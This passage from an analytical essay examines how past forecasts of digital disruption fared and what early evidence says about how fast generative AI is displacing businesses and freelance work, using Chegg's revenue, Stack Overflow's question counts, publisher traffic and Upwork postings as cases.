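Adner and Kapoor measured bottlenecks by counting trade-journal articles about problems with the two things a chipmaker had to add to each machine: the mask that holds the pattern and the light-sensitive coating on the chip. They measured room for improvement by calculating how much sharper the old machines' printing became after the new ones arrived. They then counted the years from a new generation's first sale until its yearly market share passed the old one's.

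These two conditions combine to give four patterns. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues, 2026) lists everyday examples that Adner and Kapoor have used for each.

| Bottlenecks around the new technology | Old technology's room to improve | Pattern | Result in lithography | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Creative destruction | 3 years on average, in four cases | Inkjet printers replacing dot-matrix printers |
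| Low | High | Robust coexistence | 7 years, in one case | Hybrid and conventional car engines |
| High | Low | Illusion of resilience | Neither of two new technologies took over; a later one did | Satellite navigation replacing paper maps |
| High | High | Robust resilience | More than 11 years on average, in three cases, one of which never took over | Radio tags competing with barcodes |

In one of the slow cases, both forces delayed the new technology. A generation of machines called DUV 248 used light of a shorter wavelength, which could print finer circuits but did not work with existing coatings. Chemists needed several years to develop a coating that did. In the meantime, a new kind of mask let the older machines print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, which raised the standard the new machines had to beat. The new machines took eleven years to lead the market.

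The results fit the theory closely, but Adner and Kapoor measured how much the old technology improved, which a forecaster could not have observed at the start. Slow substitution may also have caused some of the improvement, since manufacturers have more reason to develop a machine that customers are still buying. The ten cases also come from one industry with expert buyers, so they may not represent a market of households.

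The theory suggests why the lag varied more than the halving time in the older digital industries. Much of a lag may be a wait for a bottleneck to clear. Streaming depended on fast connections and film licences, and once these were in place, video rental revenue fell by almost half in four years. This pattern resembles the illusion of resilience. Applying video rental's lag to AI would include the wait for home broadband, which generative AI does not face. AI may face other delays, such as connecting it to a company's records, but there is no reason to expect those to last the same length of time.

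You can't identify the bottleneck from a sales curve alone. Scialla and colleagues simulated people who adopt a new product only after encountering it often enough within a limited time, and who drop a product they rarely use. The simulation had no prices, suppliers or supporting technologies, yet it reproduced all four patterns. An old product's steady sales might mean that few people have tried the new one, or that many have tried it and given up. Data on trials and repeat use could distinguish the two. In the first case the main obstacle may be access or awareness, while in the second the new product itself may have to improve.

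### Asking experts to rate the comparison

A forecaster who transfers a single timeline usually picks the case first and justifies it afterwards. Structured analogies, a method developed by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, requires experts to consider several cases and record how well each fits. The steps, as Green sets them out in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, are:

1. Experts list as many analogies to the target situation as they can.
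2. They rate how similar each one is to the target.
3. They match the outcome of each analogy to one of the possible outcomes of the target.
4. An administrator derives the forecast from their lists and ratings.

Having someone else do the last step makes it harder for an expert to list the analogies and then ignore them.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the method on eight conflicts by asking experts to predict the parties' decisions. Experts' unaided judgement was right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, rising to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

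That is an improvement, but the method was still wrong more often than right. The 60 percent is also uncertain evidence for the procedure, because experts with relevant experience may have been better forecasters anyway.

In a related study of unaided experts, confident forecasts were no more accurate than less confident ones. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a release from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that 28 percent of 68 high-confidence forecasts were correct, compared with 41 percent of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, the gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to favour the expert who sounds most certain.

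The tests on conflicts involved predicting which decision people would make, not when revenue would halve. One way to adapt the method is to define a few outcomes in advance, such as revenue halving within fifteen years of the start date, halving later, or not halving at all. Suppose an expert on commercial illustration rates recorded music 7 out of 10 for similarity, travel agencies 5 and newspapers 3. If the administrator follows the closest analogy, the forecast is a halving by 2037. If a second expert rates travel agencies highest, the forecast from that expert's ratings is no halving.

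The two experts can then argue about something specific. The first may think clients will accept a nearly free image as readily as listeners accepted a free song, while the second may expect illustrators to use AI themselves and keep their clients. A date taken directly from music's timeline would not have shown this disagreement. The ratings can also cover questions from Adner and Kapoor's theory, including what else a client needs before an AI image is usable and how much illustrators can improve their own service.

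The method assumes that the experts' similarity ratings reflect whatever determines the outcome, and that their lists include industries that survived. Whether these assumptions hold depends heavily on how the administrator describes the target. Green and Armstrong later applied the procedure to climate change, defining the target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed". People asked for analogies to an alarm will think of other alarms, including false ones. Similarly, experts asked for past cases of digital disruption will name newspapers and video rental long before they think of bank tellers, whose numbers grew for decades after the first cash machine.

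## How earlier forecasts of digital disruption turned out

Newspapers, photographic film and video rental come up in most discussions of disruption because they collapsed. Choosing cases by their result, which statisticians call selection on the outcome, leaves out the industries that people expected to collapse but that survived. Suppose forecasters in 2000 had named twenty industries that the internet would destroy, and five of them had halved by 2015. Anyone who studied only those five would see a collapse rate of 100 percent, when the rate among all twenty was 25 percent.

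The choice of cases also distorts the timing. An industry that takes thirty years to halve won't be among them yet, so the collapses available to study are disproportionately fast.

One remedy is to start from past forecasts and check how they turned out. But famous forecasts are also a biased sample, because people enjoy retelling the ones that failed. The next two examples show how a reasonable forecast can go wrong, but not how often that happens.

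### Printed books and universities

In August 2010 Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, said the physical book would be dead in five years, meaning that e-books would become the dominant format. The early evidence supported him. American e-book sales rose 1,260 percent between 2008 and 2010, according to Alexandra Alter's New York Times report *The Plot Twist* (2015), and the bookshop chain Borders went bankrupt in 2011.

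E-book growth then stopped well short of replacing print. In 2014 e-books had about 20 percent of the market, roughly the same as a few years earlier, and publishers' e-book sales fell in early 2015. By 2021 Americans were buying more printed books than in 2010. Publishers' figures leave out many self-published e-books, so they understate digital reading, but this can't explain the growth in print sales.

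The forecast about universities came from Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor who developed the theory of disruptive innovation. In a 2013 New York Times article, he and Michael Horn predicted that online learning would cause the bottom quarter of colleges in every tier to close or merge within ten to fifteen years. In talks, Christensen said that half of American universities could be bankrupt in about the same time.

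The 2013 forecast runs to 2028, but it is far from coming true. The number of degree-granting institutions in the United States fell from about 4,700 in 2012–13 to about 3,900 in 2020–21. Most of the losses were among for-profit colleges, which had come under pressure from federal regulators. Many of them had specialised in online degrees. Online study spread widely, but mostly through courses that existing universities ran for their own students. The forecast was right about the growth of online learning, but wrong to assume that the new technology would come from new competitors and that a cheap online course would replace a degree.

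### Checking Christensen's own cases

Christensen's theory describes one way established firms fail. They keep improving their products for their best customers, beyond what ordinary customers need. A cheaper, initially worse product enters at the bottom of the market and improves. The established firms could respond, but they neglect the threat because the new business looks unprofitable.

King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, took 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and asked 79 industry experts whether they fit the theory. To fit, the established firms had to have been improving their products steadily, overshot customers' needs, been able to respond to the disruption, and eventually failed because of it. Only seven of the 77 cases met all four conditions. In many of the others, ordinary factors such as legacy costs or economies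 of scale seemed to explain the outcome equally well.

Christensen chose these cases because he thought they illustrated disruption, so they can't show how often threatened industries collapse. They do show that a list of collapses can include several causes, even if an expert compiled it to illustrate a single cause. A forecaster who averages the halving times on such a list may therefore be combining declines that happened for different reasons.

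Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) answered their critics a few months later in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* They argued that people often apply the theory to cases it wasn't meant for, and criticise early versions that later work had corrected. They also described disruption as a process that can take decades, in which some challengers fail and some established firms survive. This is a fair defence of the theory as a way to understand competition, but it makes the theory much less useful for predicting when disruption will happen, because a forecast that allows for decades of delay and for established firms surviving can hardly turn out wrong.

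### Deloitte's 2012 map of Australia

A better test would use a forecast that covered every industry, including those the forecasters expected to be safe. The consulting firm Deloitte made one for Australia in September 2012. *Digital disruption* sorted eighteen industries by how soon digital technology would affect them (the "fuse") and how strongly (the "bang").

Deloitte expected large disruption soon in six industries that made up a third of the economy: finance, retail, media and telecommunications, professional services, real estate, and arts and recreation. It expected equally large disruption, but later, in another third of the economy, including education, health and government. It expected only small disruption in industries including wholesale trade, mining and manufacturing.

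Deloitte's economists combined 26 indicators with the judgement of the firm's specialists. To estimate how soon disruption would hit each industry, they gave equal weight to customers, employees, competitors, technology and inhibitors such as regulation. The indicators included the age of an industry's customers and whether its staff had internet access at home. None of these inputs measured how long an earlier industry had taken to decline, so the years on the map came mainly from judgement.

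Deloitte's definitions make its forecast hard to score. It defined a short fuse as major change within three years, but gave two definitions of a long fuse, four to ten years in the main text and three to five in the appendix. A big bang meant a change of 15 to 50 percent in business measures such as costs or the mix of sales channels. A bank that moved a fifth of its transactions from branches to phones could qualify as a big bang without losing any customers. Deloitte used "disruption" as a neutral term that covered opportunities as well as threats.

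*Digital or bust, firms told*, a newspaper story reposted by the convenience-store association AACS, forecast instead that major industries were in line to lose potentially half of their revenue streams within three years.

That stronger version failed, at least as far as employment can show. Professional services is the clearest case, because Deloitte's 2014 follow-up, *Harnessing the ‘bang’*, gives the original forecast for it as a 40 percent impact within two and a half years. The industry employed about 926,000 people in August 2012, calculated from growth figures published by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In February 2016, after the forecast period had ended, it employed about 1,024,000, calculated from the ten-year change in Jobs and Skills Australia's *Industry profile* (2026), and by February 2026 it employed 1,424,900.

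Retail looks more like an industry under pressure. Its employment still grew by 4.7 percent in the ten years to February 2026, while the country's four other largest employers each grew by more than 30 percent. Online shopping may have slowed retail's job growth.

Deloitte's forecast was most accurate for media and telecommunications. Employment there was 10 percent lower in February 2026 than five years earlier, and Jobs and Skills Australia's *Information Media and Telecommunications* records a fall over the twenty years to August 2024. The industry's employment had just grown by 15.8 percent in a year when Deloitte published its map, so the decline was not obvious at the time.

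Over the five years to February 2026, four of the eighteen industries lost jobs: media and telecommunications, wholesale trade, agriculture and manufacturing. Of these, only media and telecommunications was in the group Deloitte expected to be disrupted soonest and hardest. Four industries picked at random would typically include one or two from that group, so Deloitte's map did no better than chance at identifying the industries that shrank.

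Total employment in the six industries grew by 10 percent over those years, compared with 22 percent in the long-fuse, big-bang group. But growth was slowest, at under 2 percent, in mining and manufacturing, where Deloitte expected the least change. These figures start nine years after the forecast and reflect much besides technology, such as an ageing population's demand for health care. They are a better test of whether a lasting collapse followed than of whether the forecast disruption happened by 2015.

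Deloitte judged its own map more favourably. In its 2014 follow-up, it found that the revenues of the 2,000 largest Australian companies had become more spread out, with their standard deviation rising 10 percent in two years. Media and telecommunications had the third-largest increase of the eighteen industries. Revenue fell 18 percent at the newspaper publisher Fairfax and rose 41 percent at the car-listings site Carsales, which looks much like what happened to classified advertising in the United States.

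This is a weak test of the whole map, though. If every company's revenue grows by 10 percent, so does the standard deviation, even though no firm has gained on another. Utilities, a long-fuse industry, ranked sixth, which Deloitte attributed more to mergers, regulation and changing consumption than to digital technology. Deloitte acknowledged that revenue is a noisy measure. It also had a commercial interest in the result because it sold advice on responding to disruption.

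The follow-up includes a more precise forecast from Ahmed Fahour, the head of Australia Post, who said in 2014 that the letters business would have "completely evaporated" by 2025. Letter volumes kept falling, but Australia Post was still delivering letters in 2025.

### The same map for generative AI

In August 2023 Deloitte's *Generation AI* applied the scheme to generative AI. It put five industries in the short-fuse, big-bang group, together accounting for 26 percent of the Australian economy, or nearly $600 billion of activity. Finance, media and telecommunications, and professional services stayed in the group, while retail, real estate, and arts and recreation dropped out. The two additions were education, which Deloitte had predicted in 2012 would change slowly, and wholesale trade, which it had previously classed as facing only a small bang.

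Moving education to a shorter fuse makes sense if the fuse depends on the technology. In 2012 Deloitte expected slow change because of regulation and large public institutions, and both were still in place. But students could use a chatbot for an essay without waiting for their university to buy anything. In Deloitte's survey of May 2023, 58 percent of students had already used generative AI, compared with 32 percent of employees. That is good evidence of fast diffusion, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone would stop paying for a degree.

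| Industry | 2012 map | 2023 map | Employment, five years to February 2026 | Employment, year to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Soonest and hardest | Soonest and hardest | +15.8% | −2.1% |
| Media and telecommunications | Soonest and hardest | Soonest and hardest | −10.4% | −9.9% |
| Professional services | Soonest and hardest | Soonest and hardest | +20.2% | +12.4% |
| Education | Hard but slow | Soonest and hardest | +22.9% | +5.9% |
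| Wholesale trade | Small effect | Soonest and hardest | −19.2% | −9.6% |
| Retail | Soonest and hardest | Outside the top group | +3.7% | +0.7% |
| Real estate | Soonest and hardest | Outside the top group | +1.1% | −16.0% |
| Arts and recreation | Soonest and hardest | Outside the top group | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| All industries | | | +14.4% | +1.8% |

The new map runs from 2023 to 2028 but has no numbers on the impact axis, so its accuracy is even harder to check than the old map's. If Deloitte still defined a short fuse as three years, the five industries should have felt the main effect by August 2026.

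Three of the five industries lost jobs in the year to February, the latest month with employment figures. Employment across the five still grew by 4.6 percent, against 0.9 percent in the rest of the economy, because the two that grew, professional services and education, are much larger than the other three. Professional services grew fastest, and in the Australian classification it includes most computer programming firms, which do some of the work most exposed to AI.

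The household survey's yearly changes for small industries are somewhat doubtful. Real estate, for example, apparently lost 16 percent of its workers in twelve months. *Labour Account Australia*, a second official series from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, shows almost no change in media and telecommunications jobs over the year to September 2025. It also counts 582,500 jobs in wholesale trade, far more than the 314,900 workers in the household survey. The five-year fall in media employment is more convincing than the fall in the last year, but much of the five-year fall may have nothing to do with AI.

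### A forecast built from earlier adoption curves

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the timing of past technologies more systematically. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), Arnon combined the adoption curves of the personal computer (from 1981), the web (1995), cloud computing (2006) and the smartphone (2007), starting each curve at the technology's first big commercial product. After ten years, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using each technology. Arnon extended the common pattern over 35 years and applied it to generative AI, starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

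The rest of the forecast is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy exposed × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs × adoption rate

Arnon estimated that 40 percent of the economy is exposed to AI and assumed that automating 23 percent of that would be profitable, so AI would affect just under a tenth of current economic activity. Labour savings start at 25 percent and rise to 40 percent over the coming decades. In this forecast, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 points in 2027 and 0.18 points in 2030. The effect peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, and by 2035 the economy is 1.5 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

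The 2027 and 2030 figures could be compared with official data, but differences of a tenth of a point will be too small to distinguish from the usual swings and revisions in productivity statistics. The adoption assumption is easier to check, and it already looks too slow, because generative AI reached about 45 percent of employed American adults in three and a half years.

That doesn't refute the forecast, because the adoption rate in the formula refers to tasks that firms could profitably automate. A survey counts an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up one email a week as a user, but that use adds almost nothing to productivity. The other inputs may be less reliable. The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, a different kind of AI, and the cost savings come from experiments with tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.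 If current systems can do longer tasks with less supervision, both numbers could be too low even if the adoption curve is right. Arnon cautions that new data could change the estimates significantly.

### Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to disrupt jobs faster than past technologies did. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay he explained that he thinks history is a poor guide because AI could act as a "general labor substitute for humans", moving up from less skilled to more skilled work. If he is right, displaced workers can't simply move to another kind of office job.

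Amodei predicted that unemployment would rise sometime between May 2026 and May 2030. It had not risen as predicted by June 2026, when the American rate was 4.2 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, describes how Amodei's position has changed. In May 2026, Amodei suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people might expand the remaining 10 percent to fill their time and produce far more. In June, he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

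Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, published a much calmer assessment that July. He found no relative rise in unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Claude to automate, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He pointed out that no occupation consists entirely of tasks Claude handles, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

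This is good evidence against the fast end of Amodei's range, but weaker evidence about 2030. Earlier Anthropic research had set a threshold for serious trouble: unemployment doubling from 3 to 6 percent in the most exposed quarter of occupations. That had not happened when Fortune (2026) covered the research in March. But national unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent during the 2007–09 financial crisis, so a low rate in 2026 does not rule out a steep rise before Amodei's deadline.

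Unemployment by occupation is also an incomplete test of a forecast about beginners. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so she isn't counted in the unemployment rate for accountants or programmers, even if she has applied for those jobs. The forecast is also vague about entry-level work. Amodei said "could" and gave no count of entry-level white-collar jobs from which to measure a half, so only his unemployment range can be checked precisely.

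### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's economists in September 2026, presents a model that takes the speed of AI as an input. The user chooses how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how long displaced workers need to find another job. From these choices, the model calculates the state of the American economy in 2030. In the model, knowledge workers are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62 percent of the workforce.

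| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Economy in 2030, compared with no AI | Knowledge workers | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | An effect similar to the internet's | 1.6% larger | Little change | 59% |
| Substantial | Able to do half of knowledge work, though people still do most of it without AI | 8.3% larger | Employment down 4%; pay roughly flat | 56% |
| Extreme | Doing almost half of today's knowledge work | 32.4% larger | Nearly one in five unemployed; pay 11.5% lower than without AI | 45% |

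In the substantial scenario, 25 of every 1,000 workers lose their jobs in knowledge work by 2030. By then, 18 of them have moved to other occupations and 7 have not. This is serious for those people, but much smaller than the halving of an industry. In the extreme scenario, unemployed knowledge workers alone would make up more than a tenth of the workforce, so Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment fits only that scenario.

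Korinek and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them. They compare the substantial scenario with several earlier forecasts, including Penn Wharton's. This comparison seems to overstate Penn Wharton's forecast, whose yearly figures add up to a gain of about 0.6 percent by 2030, less than half the modest scenario's.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the quiet labour market of 2026 is compatible with all three, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. AI's effects may stay small, or a much larger change may only be beginning. Anthropic's economists nevertheless think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The full results can't be checked until 2030.

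Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, and around 10 percent of people gave answers in line with the extreme one. Some economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

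Two of the model's simplifications matter when comparing it with past collapses. It assumes that workers who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in the new one, but Braxton and Taska found otherwise. It also leaves out recessions, which hastened several of those collapses and could raise unemployment among office workers in any of the three scenarios.

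## Online services and freelance work since ChatGPT

If AI disruption follows the timelines of earlier digital collapses, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first industry to lose half its revenue will do so in 2033. Some online services reached that point years earlier. These are individual companies, websites and types of freelance work rather than whole industries, but they are the first cases in which generative AI itself is the substitute, so they allow an early check on the method.

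### Chegg

Chegg, an American company, sells students subscriptions to study help, mainly step-by-step answers to homework questions. Its revenue peaked at $776 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, according to edgar.tools' *CHEGG, INC*. Chegg reports its academic services, which include homework help, separately from its "skilling" business of language lessons and job training.

| Year | Total revenue | Change | Academic services | Change |
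|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $776 million | | | |
| 2022 | $767 million | −1% | | |
| 2023 | $716 million | −7% | $639 million | |
| 2024 | $618 million | −14% | $544 million | −15% |
| 2025 | $377 million | −39% | $308 million | −43% |

Revenue first fell below half its peak in 2025, which gives a halving time of four years and a lag of minus one year. Revenue from academic services alone halved in two years.

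Investors reacted well before Chegg's steepest losses. In May 2023 the company's shares lost almost half their value in one day, after its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers. Revenue fell only 7 percent that year. For 2024, Chegg wrote down its assets by $677 million, more than its revenue that year.

Chegg (2026) reported revenue of $72.7 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, down 49 percent from a year earlier. Revenue fell 51 percent from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026), and 40 percent in the third, to $46.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). If first-quarter revenue matched Chegg's forecast and fourth-quarter revenue does too, the total for 2026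 will be about $200 million, roughly a quarter of the company's peak annual revenue.

Chegg cut about 640 jobs, or 56 percent of its workforce, in two rounds during 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). It closed its American offices and ended the year with 595 employees, 411 of them outside the United States. Unlike the newspaper chains, it had little debt by then. It had borrowed $1 billion in 2020 but owed $54 million of that at the end of 2025, and nothing by September 2026.

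Chegg now wants to rebuild around skilling, and in February 2026 it forecast double-digit growth for that business. By the third quarter, skilling revenue was 6 percent lower than a year earlier.

Chegg's early peak gives some support to the view that it was in decline anyway, but the underlying trend would have to be much worse than anything visible in 2022 to explain most of the loss. The pandemic had pushed students into studying online, and some of that demand was bound to fade. Yet revenue fell by only 1 percent in 2022. At that rate, it would have been about $740 million in 2025, almost twice the actual figure. Even a decline of 5 percent a year would have left about $660 million. One year is a short record for judging a trend, however, and Chegg bought the language-learning company Busuu in 2022, so the total doesn't show how homework help was doing on its own.

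Chegg's revenue was also unusually quick to fall when fewer new customers signed up, because its existing customers graduate and it has to replace most of them every few years. A newspaper might keep a subscriber for forty years, so it could fail to attract young readers for a long time before its circulation revenue fell.

### Chatbots and Google's summaries

Chegg lost business to chatbots, which answer students' homework questions directly, and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which answer the questions before students click through to Chegg's site. Google rolled out AI Overviews broadly in August 2024.

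Chatbots must account for most of any AI effect on Chegg's revenue before Google launched AI Overviews, a period that covers the 2023 decline and much of the 2024 decline. About three-fifths of the revenue that Chegg lost between 2022 and 2025 disappeared in 2025, the first full year of Overviews. That is consistent with Chegg's complaint against Google, but students were also using chatbots more, and annual totals can't separate the two effects. Chegg also has a stake in the answer because it sued Google in February 2025 and is seeking damages.

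If Google's AI Overviews had caused a one-time drop in search traffic, the year-on-year decline in Chegg's revenue should have eased from late 2025, once both years in the comparison included them. It didn't ease until the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was still down 40 percent from a year earlier. Either Google kept adding summaries to more searches, as Chegg believes, or chatbots kept drawing students away, or both.

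Rosensweig says that Chegg still keeps a high share of its existing subscribers. If so, most of the loss comes from students who never sign up. Some of them may no longer see Chegg in their search results, while others already use ChatGPT and never search.

If Google's AI Overviews caused most of Chegg's decline, its timeline is useful mainly for forecasting disruption to businesses that get their customers from Google, because AI Overviews depend on that one company's decision about its search page. The timeline applies more widely if chatbots were the main cause.

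### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. It received 2.18 million questions in 2016, its best year, and 1.34 million in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The annual number then fell 41 percent in 2023, 49 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025, to 109,000. The site received 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026.

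The decline began before ChatGPT. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's essay based on the site's own data, dates the sustained fall to March 2018. It attributes the fall to moderators who had become quick to close questions as duplicates or as poor quality, which drove newcomers away. The company admitted in April 2018 that many people found the site hostile.

Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023 over the company's policy on AI-written posts, and concludes that the fall since 2022 can't be attributed to AI alone. That is right, but the earlier trend explains little of the fall. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8 percent a year. At that pace, the site would have received just over a million in 2025. At the faster pace of 2020 to 2022, it would have received about 820,000, still more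 than seven times the actual number.

The best evidence on the first months comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* They compared weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT handled poorly at the time. They allowed each site its own long-run trend, so Stack Overflow's earlier decline doesn't count towards the effect.

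Posts fell by an average of 16 percent relative to the other sites, and the gap had grown to about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The data end in early June 2023, just as the moderators' strike began, so the strike can't explain the drop. If anything, the estimate may be a little low, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. Questions alone fell by about 12 percent, but that estimate is less certain.

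Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that readers voted new posts up and down about as often as before, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't replacing only the worst posts. Posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which language models have the most training text.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that questions shifted from basic to advanced after ChatGPT's release. They used an AI system to grade 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in the topics with the most existing material. The researchers found no similar shift when they repeated their analysis of topics for 2019 to 2022.

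Stack Overflow received 92 percent fewer questions in 2025 than in 2022. Han and colleagues conclude that harder knowledge persists, because the share of advanced questions more than tripled. But if the questions they graded fell about as much as the rest, the number of advanced ones still dropped by roughly 70 percent or more over those three years.

Stack Overflow's question counts measure use, not revenue. Asking a question is free, and in 2024 the site's owner found a new customer for its archive when OpenAI agreed to a partnership to use it. The date when annual questions fell below half their 2016 peak also reveals little about ChatGPT's effect. This happened in 2023, but on earlier trends it would have happened in 2024 or 2025 anyway, so ChatGPT brought it forward by only a year or two. ChatGPT had more effect on the decline that followed, in which the site lost almost all its remaining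 question volume.

### Search traffic to publishers

Publishers funded by advertising need people to visit their pages, and many visits begin with a search. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Google users. AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8 percent when they appeared, and users were no more satisfied with their searches.

The experiment assigned people at random, so it is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons that search companies publish. One such comparison, by the marketing-software firm Ahrefs, linked Overviews to a 58 percent drop in clicks on the top-ranked page, up from 34.5 percent ten months earlier. Google disputes such findings and argues that the remaining clicks come from more interested readers.

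A 40 percent fall in clicks from searches that show a summary reduces a publisher's total traffic by much less than 40 percent. If a site gets 40 percent of its visits from search, and half of those searches show a summary, it loses 8 percent of its visits. The advertising company Teads reported a similar drop, with page views across its publishers down 10 to 15 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Advertisers paid more per view, but not enough to make up the difference.

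News seems to have suffered less than other subjects. Index Exchange, which runs auctions for online advertising space, recorded fewer chances to show an ad at 69 percent of its publishers in 2025, with the steepest losses in health and education. One reason may be that a summary can replace a page about flu symptoms more easily than a report of this morning's events.

Some smaller publishers have lost far more. Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, said that some of its publishers had lost as much as 60 percent of their search traffic. In Germany, Bauer Media decided to close its digital subsidiary in September 2026, cutting 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three causes. But there is no sign yet that publishers' overall traffic has halved. There has also been less time for that to happen, since the start date for publishers is August 2024 instead of November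 2022.

### Freelance writing, translation and illustration

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for early displacement because employers there can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) points out that short, on-demand jobs are especially vulnerable to changes in demand.

Most of the studies, like the Stack Overflow one, compare work that AI does well with other work on the same platform, before and after a release. Demirci and colleagues found that within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for automation-prone writing and coding jobs had fallen 21 percent relative to more manual jobs, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators arrived. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the fall by category as 30 percent in writing,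 21 percent in software and web development, and 10 percent in engineering.

Estimates for individual freelancers are smaller. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) found that among people who sold writing-related services on the marketplace Upwork and still found work, the number of jobs fell by 4.7 percent and monthly income by 5.1 percent. These figures are consistent with the larger ones because they leave out people who found no work, and because when some freelancers give up, the remaining jobs are shared among fewer people. The number of active freelancers in writing and translation did shrink, although demand shrank faster.

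*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports findings by Teutloff and colleagues on demand for freelancers. Among short jobs, demand fell most for translation and writing. In work that AI makes more useful, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

Experience helped less in occupations that AI could replace. Research cited in *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that highly rated freelancers in these occupations did no better than others, and may have done worse. A plausible explanation for both results is that skill protects freelancers when clients still need a person, but a good reputation can't maintain the price of a blog post that clients can generate for free.

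The evidence on illustration is more mixed. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that image generators reduced work and earnings for freelancers in artistic occupations. An earlier Upwork study, described in *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work*, found no effect on image work, but it tested the release of ChatGPT, which could not make pictures at the time, so an effect was unlikely.

These studies mostly cover the first year or so. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) takes a longer view. It compares 63 categories of work on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT, dividing each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A high ratio means that the work makes up a much larger share of ChatGPT use than it did of Upwork posts.

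Of the 63 categories, 43 fit the expected pattern, in which categories with a high ratio lose share on Upwork and those with a low ratio gain it. About half would fit by chance. The true relationship may be stronger, because a category with unusually little work in early 2023 would have a high ratio and then gain share as it recovered, which counts against the pattern. But 14 categories lost share even though people seldom use ChatGPT for them, so something besides AI was also changing what clients wanted.

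Content writing fared worst among the examples in the study. Its posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork's total between early 2023 and early 2025. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, so that share must have been near 5 percent. It fell to 1.8 percent by the first half of 2025 and 1.3 percent a year later. Since the total was also shrinking, the number of content-writing posts had probably halved by early 2025, and it was still falling in 2026.

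Art and illustration's share of posts fell much less, from 1.24 to 1.10 percent in the year to early 2026. The share for video and animation rose by about a third between early 2023 and late 2025, but this may not mean more jobs, because the total was shrinking.

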